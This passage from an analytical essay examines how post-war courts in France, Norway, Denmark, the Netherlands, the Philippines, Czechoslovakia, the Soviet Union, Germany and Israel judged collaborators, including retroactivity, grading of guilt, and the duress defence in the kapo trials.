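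A second reply was that the governments in London had broadcast warnings. A radio broadcast gives poorer notice than an official gazette, but it does give some. This reply is fairly strong for people who bought stolen property late in the war. On 5 January 1943 the French National Committee and seventeen Allied governments signed a declaration reserving the right to undo such transfers, and the Comité français de la Libération nationale's *Ordonnance du 12 novembre 1943* (1943) put it into effect. In Norway the Germans had confiscated most radios in 1941 but let NS members keep theirs, so the people whom the Quisling Decree threatened were better placed than their neighbours to hear about it. But a warning can only cover what people do after they could have heard it. The Norwegian decree of December 1944 came less than five months before the liberation, so it could not have warned anyone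 about what they did in 1941.

The third reply was that the alternative was lynching. The fear was reasonable, since French resistance groups and crowds killed some 9,000 to 10,000 people without a regular trial. Paul Hartmann, a minister in the Norwegian exile government, had argued as early as October 1941 that the public would keep trusting the courts only if it could see that all collaborators would be punished in some way. Norway did go on to have little such violence. Seemann (2024), in *Correlation*, compares the Norwegian trials with those in eight other countries and lists the low level of violence and the exile government's capacity for planning among their distinctive features. The planning may have helped limit the violence, but so presumably did the German army's surrender in Norway without a battle for the country.

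Even if the promise of punishment did save lives, that is a reason for the state to detain suspects and open trials quickly, not evidence that a particular defendant deserves punishment. A court that convicts someone mainly to calm a crowd is partly doing what the crowd would have done itself. The justification also ends once the danger has passed, and the Norwegian government seems to have thought by August 1945 that the danger was largely over.

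None of these replies does much to justify punishing mere membership. Norway's law made membership of NS a status offence, which punishes belonging to a group rather than a particular act. *The Penalty of ‘Loss of Civil Rights’ during the Norwegian Treason Trials* describes a 68-year-old consul-general, named Stephanson in the case, who joined NS in September 1940 and was mostly a passive member. NS had been a legal party before the war, and in the autumn of 1940 the Germans made it the only legal one. The exile government itself held that the party's conduct after the invasion had turned it into a party of traitors, so it is hard to call joining in the first months plainly wrong. Norwegian lawyers could point to § 86 of the old penal code, which already punished helping an enemy in wartime. Applying it to an organiser or a recruiter is plausible, but applying it to a passive member means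 treating membership itself as military assistance.

The warning of January 1942 came about sixteen months after Stephanson joined the party, so it could make him guilty only of staying, and that charge is fair only if he could have left safely. The risk that party members would be lynched was a reason to protect them.

The best argument for acting against former party members is probably the one made in October 1941, that a state need not employ people it cannot trust. This argument concerns their future conduct and does not depend on their having committed a crime. It can therefore justify keeping them out of the police or a ministry, but not barring them from their trade or taking away their vote for life.

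### The nullity of Vichy's acts

An obvious defence for a French official on trial was that he had obeyed the law of his country. The French Sénat recounts that the two houses of parliament met at Vichy on 10 July 1940 and gave Pétain full powers to issue a new constitution, so he had not simply seized power.

De Gaulle's government, the Gouvernement provisoire de la République française, addressed this in its *Ordonnance du 9 août 1944 relative au rétablissement de la légalité républicaine* (1944). Under the first article, the Republic had never ceased to exist in law, so all constitutional acts, laws and regulations since 16 June 1940, the day Pétain became head of the government, were void. Lochak (2017), in *L’œuvre législative de Vichy, d’hier à aujourd’hui*, recalls that this period is usually described as a parenthesis that opened that day and closed with the ordinance.

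Taken literally, this would have removed the legal basis for four years of ordinary administration. The ordinance therefore requires each annulment to be stated expressly and leaves all other acts, such as Vichy's rules on putting bulls to stud, provisionally in force. In *Le rétablissement de la légalité pénale républicaine à la Libération*, Gibaud-Croset calls the result a validation of Vichy's legislation as a block, with exceptions. The jurist René Cassin had opposed this approach, while François de Menthon, the commissioner for justice, favoured it as more practical. The exceptions included the antisemitic laws, the special courts and forced labour for the enemy. Annexes listed a further 39 texts as void from the beginning and 80 as void only for the future.

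For an official, the law he had obeyed might thus turn out never to have been law. A gendarme who rounded up men for forced labour in Germany had applied a void act, while a colleague who enforced some technical regulation had applied a valid one. Morally this is a sensible outcome, because the void laws were mostly ones that a decent official should have wanted no part in. But nobody had the list in 1942. Where an order was plainly wicked, declaring it void adds little to the case against the man who followed it. Where it was not, the declaration is retroactive law by another route. (French purge law did allow some excuse to subordinates who had strictly followed orders and shown no initiative of their own.)

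The same government also made retroactive law in favour of resisters. An ordinance of 6 July 1943 declared acts legitimate if people had committed them after 10 July 1940 to serve the liberation of France, even if they had been offences at the time. Special chambers reviewed the convictions and had to consider motive, which French criminal law normally ignored. In one case that Gibaud-Croset cites, the Paris chamber accepted that a man convicted of theft had only wanted to harm the Germans. The doctor Marcel Petiot unsuccessfully tried a similar defence for 27 murders. Clearing people retroactively raises no problem comparable to punishing them retroactively, since the ban on retroactive law exists to protect defendants.

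### Denmark before 29 August 1943

Denmark could not declare its own government void, because the ministers who had cooperated with Germany had held office lawfully, and some were back in office. Vilhelm Buhl, prime minister when parliament passed the supplement, had asked Danes over the radio in September 1942 to report saboteurs.

Official cooperation ended on 28 August 1943, when the government rejected a German ultimatum whose demands included hostages and a ban on strikes. It stopped governing the next day. After the liberation, drafters disagreed about whether the new law should cover acts since 29 August 1943 or all acts since the invasion. The resistance wanted it to start from the invasion, and it did. In return, § 1 exempts an act from punishment if it took place before 29 August 1943 and the person was following a law, an order or an instruction.

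The exemption was useful to policemen who had arrested communists, because they could say that they had orders. According to Aarhus University, the Danish police detained hundreds of prominent communists in 1941, many more than the Germans had required, and the government banned their party. The men of the Free Corps Denmark had a weaker claim to the exemption. The government had agreed to the corps, which sent some 3,000 volunteers to the Eastern Front, but it had not ordered anyone to join. Many were prosecuted after the war.

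Obeying an order differs from accepting an offer, because the volunteer could have stayed at home. But both men had relied on the same government, and it is odd for a state to agree to a military unit and later treat enlisting in it as a crime. The government's consent seems at least a good reason for a lighter sentence for someone who joined before 29 August 1943, but it does not excuse someone who joined a German unit after that date.

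### Suspended allegiance in the Philippines

In the Philippines, the dispute was over whether people still owed allegiance to the lawful government during the Japanese occupation. Anastacio Laurel (not the wartime president, José Laurel) asked the Supreme Court to release him from custody. He argued that the occupation had suspended the government's sovereignty, and his allegiance with it, so he could not have committed treason. He also argued that sovereignty had changed hands when the country became an independent republic in 1946.

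In *Anastacio Laurel v. Eriberto Misa* (1947), the majority of the Supreme Court of the Philippines rejected both arguments. The judges reasoned that a foreigner owes obedience to the country he is staying in for as long as it protects him, but a citizen's allegiance is permanent. Under the Hague Regulations of 1907, the treaty rules on occupation, an occupier takes over the exercise of government but the ousted state keeps sovereignty, so its citizens still owe it allegiance. Independence did not change the offended party, which was the Filipino people both before and after it.

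The judges accepted that an occupier may suspend other political laws and that the inhabitants must obey many of his orders, but they held that the law of treason stayed in force. Allegiance required only that citizens not side with the enemy, and an occupying army could protect itself without abolishing that duty. Someone whom the Japanese illegally forced to help could submit "without becoming a traitor". The judges also worried that Laurel's theory would let any invader legally recruit a country's own citizens to fight against it.

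Justice Paras dissented, drawing his best argument from the court's own earlier rulings. The court had held that political laws were suspended during the occupation, and that a prisoner could not invoke the constitution's protections for the accused because the constitution had not been in force. Paras asked why the treason article should be any different. If it had also been suspended until the liberation, applying it to acts committed during the occupation was retroactive punishment. The majority did not really explain why occupation should suspend a citizen's rights but not his duties.

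The rest of the dissent is less persuasive. Paras wrote that everyone who relied on public order to survive had given the enemy aid and comfort, and that this feigned cooperation had kept the guerrillas fed. But the majority had not proposed to punish people for obeying. Paras also thought prosecutors could charge spies and informers with ordinary crimes against their victims. That would probably work for informers, but a recruiter or propagandist may have no particular victim. In *People v. Claro Castillo* (April 1947), the Supreme Court of the Philippines rejected the same argument simply by citing Laurel's case.

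## How did the courts sort the guilty into grades?

The liberated countries wanted something between acquittal and the heavy penalties of treason law for people who had only paid dues to a collaborationist party. Most of these countries set up several kinds of court or board, each with its own range of penalties, so the prosecutor's choice of where to send a case could matter as much as the trial itself.

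### France's three courts

The High Court of Justice, which de Gaulle's government created in November 1944, tried the people who had governed under Vichy: Pétain, his ministers and secretaries of state, and the residents-general who ran French protectorates. Its first jurors came from two lists, one of Resistance members and one of parliamentarians who had voted against giving Pétain full powers in 1940, so they were hardly neutral. Defendants came before this court because of their rank, but rank alone did not determine their sentences. In March 1945, the court sentenced Jean-Pierre Esteva, the resident-general in Tunisia, to life detention instead of death because he had helped some patriots in May 1943, just before he left the country.

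The courts of justice, in which a professional judge sat with four jurors, tried lesser figures for crimes under the existing penal code. Under the ordinance that created them, quoted in Le Gal's *Réflexions sur le crime d'indignité nationale et la peine de dégradation nationale* (2015), they judged acts that were already crimes on 16 June 1940 and that showed an intention to favour the enemy's undertakings. Intention is not quite the same as motive. A contractor who built bunkers could say that he wanted a profit, not a German victory. A court could accept this, or it could answer that he knew what the bunkers were for. His reasons would then affect only his sentence, which could range from prison to death.

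The civic chambers dealt with national indignity. They also consisted of a judge and four jurors, but they could not send anyone to prison. According to Urvoas (2015), *Rapport d'information sur l'indignité nationale*, a report to the law committee of the French National Assembly, a government commissioner both investigated and prosecuted each case, the chamber could decide in the absence of the accused, and the only appeal was on points of law.

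A chamber could find the accused guilty if he had served in a Vichy government, held a senior post in its propaganda services or its Commissariat for Jewish Questions, or published articles in favour of the enemy or of racism. Joining a collaborationist organisation or staying in one was also enough, "even without active participation". The chamber did not have to find that he had hurt anyone. Friendships and love affairs with Germans did not count by themselves. The writer Albert Camus, whom Urvoas quotes, thought the law was meant for people who had managed to betray their country while respecting its laws.

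An ordinance of December 1944 named the penalty national degradation. It consisted of about fourteen sanctions. Convicts lost the vote, the right to stand for election, their decorations and any military rank. They could not hold a public job, teach, practise as lawyers or notaries, run a bank, write regularly for a newspaper, sit on a jury or act as a guardian. The chamber could also ban them from living in certain places and confiscate some or all of their property. These penalties could last for life.

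National indignity was a fairly coarse grade because judges could not choose among its main sanctions, so a passive party member and a senior propagandist lost the same rights. The penalty also became harsher over time. Urvoas counts 13 legal disabilities in 1944 and 27 by 1951, and later additions included a ten percent surcharge on taxes and the loss of compensation for war damage.

The same penalty hurt some people much more than others. In 2015, Le Gal advised the French parliament on whether to bring it back for jihadists. He thought it had hit many collaborators hard because, unlike the jihadists, they had a position to lose and considered themselves loyal to France. By the same reasoning, it would have troubled a retired officer much more than a drifter who informed for money, even though the drifter had probably done more harm.

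The ordinance of August 1944 allowed rehabilitation, which could lift the penalty, for people who had distinguished themselves in fighting Germany or taken an active part in the Resistance after the acts held against them. Leaving a collaborationist party was not enough. It seems reasonable to give more credit for undoing harm than for withdrawing, but the rule also favoured people who had the health and contacts to join an underground group. As a result, a propagandist with such contacts could clear his name more easily than a passive party member who had gone home and kept quiet.

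### Norway's treason courts

Norway put party members, profiteers and informers through the same system. The Treason Decree of December 1944, and the act that replaced it in 1947, divided their offences into four classes. Statistisk Sentralbyrå's *Statistikk over landssvik 1940-1945* (1954), the official statistics on the trials, describes them:

- Membership meant belonging to NS or a connected organisation after 8 April 1940, or applying or agreeing to join.
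- Support meant helping such an organisation or its criminal measures.
- Economic treason meant doing business with the enemy in an improper way.
- Active treason covered other acts that the penal code or the military code already treated as crimes against the state.

Under the decree's test for economic treason, business with the Germans was normally improper if the owner had approached them himself, worked in close understanding with them, or tried to speed up or expand the work without being forced to. A firm that accepted an order and did the minimum was therefore in a better position than one that asked for more.

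The four classes are not simple grades of guilt. Statistisk Sentralbyrå warns that the court usually chose which law to apply according to the penalty. The decree allowed at most three years in prison or forced labour, while § 86 of the old penal code, on helping the enemy, normally started at three years. The court therefore used the decree for an informer who deserved two years and § 86 for one who deserved six. This reversed the usual order, in which a court settles the crime before the sentence. It probably did little injustice in itself, since the sentence could still fit the conduct, but it makes the label on a Norwegian conviction poor evidence of what the person did.

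The mildest result was a waiver of prosecution. The next grade was the *forelegg*, a written penalty that a suspect could accept to avoid a trial and that then had the force of a judgment. Prosecutors ordinarily used it only for fines, but a law of February 1946 let them offer treason suspects up to a year in prison. The Director of Public Prosecutions found this especially useful where a suspect had already spent about that long in custody. It saved a great deal of work. It also gave a man who had been locked up for eight months a strong reason to sign whether or not he thought he was guilty, because signing might let him go home. Suspects in more serious cases went to trial and faced fines, loss of rights, and prison or forced labour, and the gravest crimes could be punished by death.

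Norwegian courts took civil rights from 44,406 of the 46,085 people they sentenced, according to *The Penalty of ‘Loss of Civil Rights’ during the Norwegian Treason Trials*. The wartime decrees had treated these rights as a package, much like the French one, but after August 1945 the courts could choose which rights to remove. The Supreme Court considered a defendant's age and his chances of finding work, and only 48 people ever lost the full set. The majority refused to impose the full loss even on former NS ministers, though one dissenting judge wanted two of them to be regarded "as dead in civic terms". Denmark also began with a fixed package, which several Danish judges called "foolish", and made it more flexible in June 1946.

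Norwegian courts considered a defendant's rank partly because of the example he set. The local court gave Stephanson, a consul-general who had been mostly passive, a harsh sentence because he was well educated and his prewar standing lent the party some legitimacy. The Supreme Court restored his right to own property but left him without several other rights. A well-known member does make a party look more respectable, which is a reason to blame him somewhat more than an unknown one, though his influence is hard to measure.

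The most contentious question was whether passive membership could be treason at all. In the Haaland case the Supreme Court held, by seven votes to four, that it could count as help to the enemy under § 86. On the majority's view, the events of 9 April and 25 September 1940 had turned NS from an ordinary party into an organisation that worked for a German victory, so each member helped the enemy indirectly by supporting it. (On the second of those dates the Germans had banned the other parties.)

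Dues could help an enemy by this reasoning, but a conviction also required intent. A man who had joined NS because he wanted Germany to win differed in intent from one who had joined to keep his job, or because he hoped the party would protect Norwegian interests. Vaale (2024), in *Intended Pariahs*, finds that the penal code called for a careful assessment of intent, but that in the trials of some 30,000 passive members the courts mostly made only a summary one, and their views of guilt varied considerably. This was the weakest part of the Norwegian system, because it punished membership as treason while often skipping the inquiry that could have shown whether a particular member had meant to help the enemy.

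### Special courts and tribunals in the Netherlands

The Dutch sometimes distinguished between being *fout* (wrong), which was a matter of conviction, and making mistakes, which came from misjudging the situation. *Failures and mistakes* (de Haan, 2010) quotes the resistance editor Henk van Randwijk, who thought the wartime division into right and wrong was useful for deciding whom to trust with a secret. But he thought it would lead to grave injustice if people kept using it after the danger had passed.

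The special courts tried people for particular crimes, such as betraying someone to the Germans. Their penalties ranged from loss of civic rights to death. The courts generally punished informing on Jews more severely than informing on other people, because almost all the betrayed Jews were killed.

People who had committed no specific crime but had failed to behave as loyal citizens went before tribunals of laymen. The accused were mainly war profiteers and members of the NSB, the Dutch Nazi party. Any citizen could file a complaint against another. There was no public prosecutor and no right of appeal. The tribunals could detain people, withdraw their civic rights and confiscate their property. De Haan reports that almost all the convictions led to some confinement.

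This arrangement is hard to defend. The less serious cases had weaker safeguards, even though the tribunals could take away a person's liberty, which a French civic chamber could not do. A complaint system also encourages neighbours to pursue private quarrels, and denunciations during the occupation had already shown how easily that happens.

The Dutch also relied heavily on conditional release. Prosecutors released many people suspected of lesser offenses without a trial if they accepted certain conditions, which often included supervision. A foundation recruited volunteers to supervise them and help them return to ordinary life. This could be the best result available to a minor party member, but he had usually already been held in a detention camp, a punishment that no court had imposed.

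Officials faced a separate purge of the civil service. Purge boards could reprimand an official, demote him, or dismiss him with or without half his pay. About a third of the purged civil servants counted as *fout*. This group included NSB members and women who had been involved with German personnel. In France, such involvement was not enough by itself for a finding of national indignity.

### The Czech decrees and the Soviet rules of 1943

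In the Czech lands, President Edvard Beneš's Great Decree of June 1945 covered serious crimes. It set up extraordinary people's courts, each with a professional judge and four lay members. Defendants could not appeal, and the authorities normally carried out a death sentence within two hours.

The decree graded informers by what happened to their victims. The minimum sentence was five years in prison, or ten if the victim lost his liberty, and the penalty was death if the victim died. This rule is simple to apply and gives weight to the harm. But two people who wrote much the same letter could get either five years in prison or a death sentence, depending on how the Gestapo acted on it.

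Under the Great Decree, a defendant who had acted with special zeal or from a plainly reprehensible motive could not plead that he had only done his duty. But a court could go below the minimum sentence for someone who had later helped to free the country.

The Small Decree of October 1945 covered offences against national honour, meaning unseemly conduct that offended the national feelings of Czechs or Slovaks. Local administrative committees could impose up to a year in prison, a fine or a public reprimand. Examples in the interior ministry's instructions included membership in fascist organisations and unnecessary social contact with Germans. Like national indignity, this was an intermediate grade, but it was even less precise, since hardly anyone in 1942 could have known how much contact a local committee would later consider necessary.

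The Soviet Union started grading collaborators earlier than most, while the Germans still held much of its territory. A decree of April 1943 prescribed hanging for German war criminals and for Soviet spies and traitors, and 15 to 20 years of hard labour for local accomplices. In July a military tribunal in Krasnodar tried eleven Soviet citizens who had served a German killing unit. It sentenced eight to death and the other three to 20 years.

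The decree did not distinguish very clearly between traitors and accomplices, and courts applied the terms inconsistently, so the Soviet Supreme Court issued guidance in November 1943. Traitors included people who had served in the Gestapo or in leading administrative posts, betrayed partisans, or taken part in killings. Accomplices had given the Germans lesser but active help, such as collecting food for them or restoring factories. The court exempted people who had held posts under the Germans but helped the partisans, as well as minor employees, doctors, agronomists and other specialists who had merely done their jobs.

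On paper this was one of the more sensible schemes, because it took into account what a person had done in his post. But the penalties were extreme. A minor employee was supposed to go free while an accomplice could get 20 years, and that gap was far too wide when courts could easily confuse the two. Soviet tribunals also did not always respect the exemptions.

### Denazification and the five categories

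German denazification differed from the trials of collaborators because it judged people for supporting their own government, but it produced the most elaborate scale of the period. The American authorities began in 1945 with a questionnaire of 131 questions, which people had to complete to keep or obtain a responsible position. False answers were risky because the Americans had captured the Nazi party's membership files.

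In March 1946 the states of the American zone adopted a Law for Liberation from National Socialism and Militarism. Adults now had to complete a shorter form, and tribunals staffed by Germans placed those who appeared to be implicated in one of five categories:

- Major offenders had committed crimes for the regime or held some of its highest positions. They could get up to ten years in a labour camp.
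- Offenders were activists, militarists and profiteers, who could get up to five years.
- Lesser offenders would have counted as offenders, but for some special reason deserved milder treatment. They went on probation.
- Followers had been no more than nominal supporters and usually paid a fine.
- Exonerated persons had actively resisted the regime as far as they could and had suffered for it.

The law presumed a person's category from his rank or office, using a list in an appendix. Someone who had joined the party before May 1937, for example, was presumed to be an offender and had to prove that he belonged in a lower category. The law also required tribunals to consider a person's conduct as a whole, not his membership alone. As a result, a very large number of people started in a high category and had both the right and a good reason to argue for a lower one.

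The tribunals graded people using affidavits from priests, employers and neighbours, who testified that the respondent had been a decent man who had never believed in Nazism. Germans called these papers "Persil certificates", after the washing powder. The tribunal members lived in the same towns as the people they judged, and few witnesses wanted to speak against a neighbour who would be back at work within the year. Respondents could also appeal, and the appeal chambers often moved them to a less serious category.

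Tribunals dealt with many of the simple cases first, so many serious ones came up in 1947 and 1948, when the Americans wanted to finish. Amendments to the law then let prosecutors charge many presumed offenders as followers from the start. The historian Lutz Niethammer called the tribunals a "follower factory", and in the American zone followers ended up as about three quarters of the people they assigned to a category.

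The definitions were also part of the problem, because exoneration required active resistance. A member who had done nothing good or bad could therefore hardly be judged less guilty than a follower. Convincing affidavits moved committed Nazis down into the same category. By the end, the label "follower" was a poor guide to how much someone had supported the regime.

### What raised or lowered a grade

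The systems used many of the same factors, although they gave them different weight.

| System | What raised the grade | What lowered it | Where motive counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| France, High Court and courts of justice | Rank, harm to persons, active help to the enemy | Help to the Resistance | Intent to favour the enemy was a condition in the courts of justice; other motives mattered mainly in sentencing |
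| France, civic chambers | Senior office, propaganda, membership even if passive | Later combat or active Resistance work | Hardly at all |
| Norway | Senior position, party activity, informing, seeking German business | Youth, passivity | Intent was formally required but often assessed briefly; motive counted in sentencing |
| Netherlands | Harm to persons, above all to Jews; party membership; profit | For officials, having made a mistake without sharing the cause | Mainly in sentencing and in the civil-service purge |
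| Czech lands | Party office, consequences of informing, zeal | Help in freeing the country | A base motive formally ruled out the plea of duty |
| Soviet Union | Leading posts, violence, betrayal of partisans | Help to partisans, routine professional work | Not formally |
| Germany, American zone | Listed ranks, early membership, profit | Leaving the party, help to the persecuted, resistance | Seeking personal advantage formally defined a profiteer; otherwise weighed with conduct |

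Harm to people is probably the best of these factors because it matters most to the victims and a court can often prove it without guessing at anyone's thoughts. Rank is even easier to prove, but it only shows that someone had the opportunity to do harm. A village policeman who killed people did more harm than a high official who used his position to protect them.

Courts mostly considered knowledge as part of intent, seldom as a separate factor. There was little dispute about whether the usual defendant knew whom he was helping, since he could see who was occupying his country. It was harder to judge what he knew about the consequences. An informer could expect a hidden Jewish family to suffer worse than a neighbour who listened to the BBC, which makes the heavier Dutch sentences easier to justify than a scale based only on the outcome.

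Joining early or joining late could count against a person. In Germany early members were more suspect, because they had joined before it was advantageous. In an occupied country a late recruit was in some ways worse, since by then he had seen how the occupier behaved and might have heard the warnings from London. The Danish law published by Retsinformation used dates differently, exempting people who had followed lawful Danish orders before 29 August 1943. It also let the authorities waive prosecution or reduce the penalty for people who had followed such orders later. This gave the courts some room to recognise that an official's position had changed overnight even though he was still following the same instructions.

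The date a member left the party received less attention than it deserved. Norwegian prosecutors' case forms often gave only the date a membership began, and Statistisk Sentralbyrå then assumed it had lasted until the liberation. Yet many members did leave. The party peaked at 49,650 members in September 1943, including its youth organisation, while just over 60,000 people seem to have belonged to it at some point. At least ten thousand had therefore either left before the peak or joined after it. Some of the missing members had died, and the figures do not show what consequences the others faced, but leaving was evidently possible for a good many people. Leaving while the Germans were still in power is fairly good evidence that someone had changed his mind or had never believed strongly in the party.

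### The clerk who left in 1943

Suppose a clerk in a town hall joined the main collaborating party in 1941, paid his dues, harmed no one and left in 1943.

In France he might have joined Marcel Déat's party, the RNP. A court of justice would have had little evidence against him, because paying dues is weak evidence of an intention to favour the enemy. A civic chamber could easily have convicted him because he had joined, even though he did nothing as a member and later left. He would have lost his vote and his job at the town hall, along with the other parts of the penalty, but he would not have gone to prison. If he had joined the Resistance after leaving the party, the chamber could have lifted the penalty.

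A Norwegian clerk who had joined NS would have been guilty of treason on the same facts. He had also stayed in the party for a year or more after the Quisling Decree of January 1942, so he could not easily claim he had not been warned. The prosecutor would probably have offered him a *forelegg* with a fine and the loss of some rights, often for ten years. Losing those rights could have further effects that nobody had planned. Prewar laws denied various occupational licences to people who had lost their civil rights, so if he could no longer work at the town hall, he might also have been unable to set up as a tradesman. An older man could also lose his pension.

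In the Netherlands he would have been a former NSB member and might well have spent months in a detention camp before anyone examined his case. A tribunal could then have extended his confinement and taken away his vote, typically for ten years, unless a prosecutor had released him on conditions. The purge board would have considered his job separately and might have dismissed him for the same membership.

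The German law classed as a follower any member who had only paid his dues and attended compulsory meetings, which describes the clerk almost exactly. If he had joined as late as 1941, he would probably have paid a fine, unless an amnesty covered him. In the Czech lands, a local committee could have punished him under the Small Decree with anything from a reprimand to a year in prison. The party he joined had no real Soviet equivalent, but under the Soviet guidance of November 1943 a minor clerk who had harmed nobody should have gone free.

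The French penalty seems to fit the clerk's conduct best, because he had given the town good reason to doubt his loyalty. It would have been reasonable to take away his post for a few years, but not to bar him from teaching or voting for life. Norway's later practice of choosing which rights to take away suited the person better, but it came with a treason conviction that he hardly deserved. Confining him, as a Dutch tribunal could, is the hardest to justify, because he was no danger to anyone and had already left.

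His case would have been very different if he had also sent the police a single letter in 1942 with the address of a Jewish family in hiding. In France he would then have faced a court of justice, and in the Netherlands a special court that treated the betrayal of Jews especially severely. A Norwegian court could have applied either the decree or § 86, depending on the sentence it had in mind. Under the Czech Great Decree he would have faced the death penalty if any of the family had died. Leaving the party a year later would not have helped him much in any of these courts.

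## How far did coercion excuse?

The clerk in the town hall chose to join the party, and if he wrote to the police he chose that as well. Many other defendants claimed that they had had no choice. Courts treat this claim as a plea of duress. The wording of the defence varies between legal systems, but most of them require something like this:

- The threat was grave, usually death or serious injury, and it was imminent.
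- The person had no reasonable way out, such as running away or only pretending to obey.
- The harm he did was not out of proportion to the harm he feared.
- He was not at fault for getting into the situation, for instance by joining a gang whose methods he knew.

A villager who guides a patrol to a grain store at gunpoint meets all four conditions. A man who informs on his neighbour for fear of losing his job fails the first. Wartime cases are often harder to judge, because the danger was constant and did not need to be stated.

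Legal systems disagree most about whether duress excuses killing. English courts do not accept it as a defence to murder, while German law can excuse someone who kills to save his own life or that of a close relative. Where duress does not excuse a killing, it can reduce the sentence, possibly by many years, but the defendant is still convicted of murder.

### Germans who refused to shoot

After the war, many members of the German killing units claimed that their superiors would have shot them for disobeying. Researchers have looked hard for such cases. The historian David Kitterman collected 85 cases of Germans who refused to take part in killing civilians or prisoners, and found none whom the authorities had executed for refusing. More than half suffered no consequences, while others received a reprimand, a transfer or a setback in their careers. Christopher Browning's study of Reserve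 Police Battalion 101 describes how the battalion's commander let the older men excuse themselves before a massacre at Józefów in July 1942. Only about a dozen of some 500 men stepped forward at that point, and the commander protected them.

The lack of documented punishments doesn't prove there were none, since many files have been lost. A frightened policeman in 1942 also didn't know what Kitterman would later find. German courts made some allowance for this by letting a defendant plead duress if he sincerely but wrongly believed he would be killed for refusing. The plea was much less credible from a man who had seen a comrade refuse and come to no harm.

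None of this carries over to prisoners. A German policeman belonged to the organisation that gave the order, had a rank and some legal protection, and could easily be replaced by another man who would do the shooting. A Jewish prisoner had no such standing, and a guard could kill him for much less than refusing an order. Primo Levi, an Italian chemist and writer who survived Auschwitz, made the same distinction. He held that the Germans who pleaded superior orders had risked at worst a setback or a transfer to the front, while prisoners made to work in the crematoria had to obey at once or die.

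The Trawniki guards, whom the SS recruited from starving prisoners of war, were somewhere between coerced prisoners and willing collaborators. They had rifles and wages, but the Germans executed some who deserted or disobeyed.

### Israel's law of 1950

Holocaust survivors who reached Israel sometimes recognised people who had beaten or arrested them. Some had been kapos, prisoners whom the SS put in charge of other prisoners, and others had served in the Jewish police of the ghettos. Porat (2019), in *How Israel’s Justice System Dealt With Alleged Jewish Collaborators in Concentration Camps*, recounts that freed inmates lynched and beat such people in 1945, and that clashes broke out again in Palestine. In August 1950 the Israeli parliament passed the Nazis and Nazi Collaborators (Punishment) Law. The justice minister expected to use it more against Jews already living in Israel than against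 Nazis, who were unlikely to come there.

One member of parliament, Zerach Warhaftig, wanted separate provisions for Nazis and Jews, arguing that the Nazi was a murderer and the Jew had acted under force. Haim Wilkenfeld, who had drafted the original bill, replied that an SS man and a kapo might have beaten inmates in the same camp, and he did not see how the law could treat them differently. Yisrael Bar-Yehuda opposed any excuse for duress, arguing that a man who killed someone to save his own daughter from rape and murder was still criminally responsible. His party was close to the youth movements that had led the ghetto uprisings, which probably made him less patient with people who had obeyed.

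Israel's parliament allowed only a narrow excuse. It suspended several ordinary defences, including necessity, and replaced them with section 10, which applied only to defendants who had belonged to a persecuted group. According to the text in the Jewish Virtual Library's *Basic Laws of Israel* (1950), a court had to release such a person if he had acted "to save himself from the danger of immediate death threatening him" and had done his best to avert the consequences. It also had to release him if he had acted "with intent to avert consequences more serious than those which resulted" and had actually averted them. Neither rule covered murder or the crimes in section 1 (crimes against the Jewish people, crimes against humanity and war crimes).

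The rule about immediate death was stricter than ordinary duress in that neither a threat of torture nor a threat to the defendant's child was enough. But it was also more generous, because it had no test of proportion and no condition about how the defendant had come to hold his post. A policeman who gave away a hiding place with a gun at his head could go free even if several people died, as long as he had done what he could for them. The rule about averting something worse was a lesser-evil plea, in which the defendant claimed to have served the occupier to prevent greater harm. It did not require any threat to the defendant himself.

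Section 11 allowed a lighter sentence for some defendants who did not qualify for release. A court could reduce the sentence if the ordinary defences, which the law had suspended, would have excused the defendant and he had tried to limit the harm. It could also do so if he had meant to prevent something worse. But the sentence for a section 1 crime could not fall below ten years. Israel's *The Crime of Genocide (Prevention and Punishment) Law* (1950) set the same minimum for a person who committed genocide in circumstances that would normally excuse him.

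### From Jungster to Barenblat

By the early 1960s, Israel had tried nearly 40 survivors under the law, most of them former kapos (Tall 2006, *Trying Those who Cannot be Tried*). The early sentences were harsh. According to Porat, in the first year and a half district courts sent six former kapos to prison for an average of almost five years and sentenced a seventh, Yehezkel Jungster, to death.

A Tel Aviv court had convicted Jungster of crimes against humanity for torturing and beating camp inmates and sentenced him to death. The judges immediately announced that they would ask the president to commute the sentence because he had lost a leg and had a heart ailment, according to the Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *First Israeli Sentenced to Death for Torturing Nazi Victims*, which spells his name Ingster. The Supreme Court then held that his acts were not crimes against humanity and reduced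 the sentence to two years.

The beatings and the pressure on Jungster were the same at both hearings, and the difference between hanging and two years in prison depended on the legal category. Porat thinks the prosecutors had never expected a death sentence. They hurriedly amended other indictments to rule one out, but went on charging functionaries with lesser crimes. In the known cases from the whole period up to 1972, courts convicted about two thirds of the defendants, and the average prison term was 28 months. These figures are rough because many files are still sealed.

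Hirsch Barenblat's case shows how much the courts' attitude later changed. According to History Today's *Kapo Trials*, a man in the audience at a kibbutz concert in 1960 shouted that Barenblat, a conductor at the Israeli Opera, was a kapo and a murderer. During the war, Barenblat had been a senior officer of the Jewish police in Będzin, in occupied Poland. A district court convicted him on five counts and sentenced him to five years in prison. In the Supreme Court of Israel's *Berenblat v. Attorney General* (1964), all three judges voted to acquit him.

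On the most serious count, the trial court had believed a single witness, a kitchen worker at the town orphanage. He testified that Barenblat had led policemen who dragged hidden children out of the attic to fill a transport. The appeal judges thought this evidence was too isolated to support a conviction after more than twenty years. None of the books and articles about Będzin before the court mentioned the incident, although several harshly criticized the Jewish police. Porat writes that a scene much like this one made him think, for a time, that prosecution was right. If the incident happened, it probably deserved punishment. Barenblat said that he had been trying to rescue children on a different occasion. He did not plead that anyone had forced him to drag children out.

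Another count charged Barenblat with "delivering up" persecuted people to the enemy on 12 August 1942. That day the Germans gathered some 30,000 Jews on two sports grounds and sorted them for release, forced labour or death, and Barenblat ordered his men to stop people from moving between the groups. Justice Haim Cohn reasoned that nobody could deliver up people who were already surrounded by German machine guns. This is convincing as a strict reading of a criminal statute.

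Cohn's other argument is weaker, because it would excuse almost anyone who had kept order for the Germans. He wrote that blocking a real chance of escape would be "criminal and wicked and cannot be justified", but held that section 10 would excuse Barenblat anyway. By keeping order, Barenblat might have stopped the Germans from firing into the crowd, and he might have thought that gunfire would kill more people than could escape. Barenblat had mentioned the shooting only at the very end of his testimony. Cohn replied that a man who acts by instinct in front of machine guns cannot be expected to explain his intentions later, and that the prosecution had to disprove the defence once there was some evidence for it. He also thought a person could reasonably choose a later danger to many over the immediate death of a few, because rescue might still come. About 5,000 of those selected for death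 did get away before deportation.

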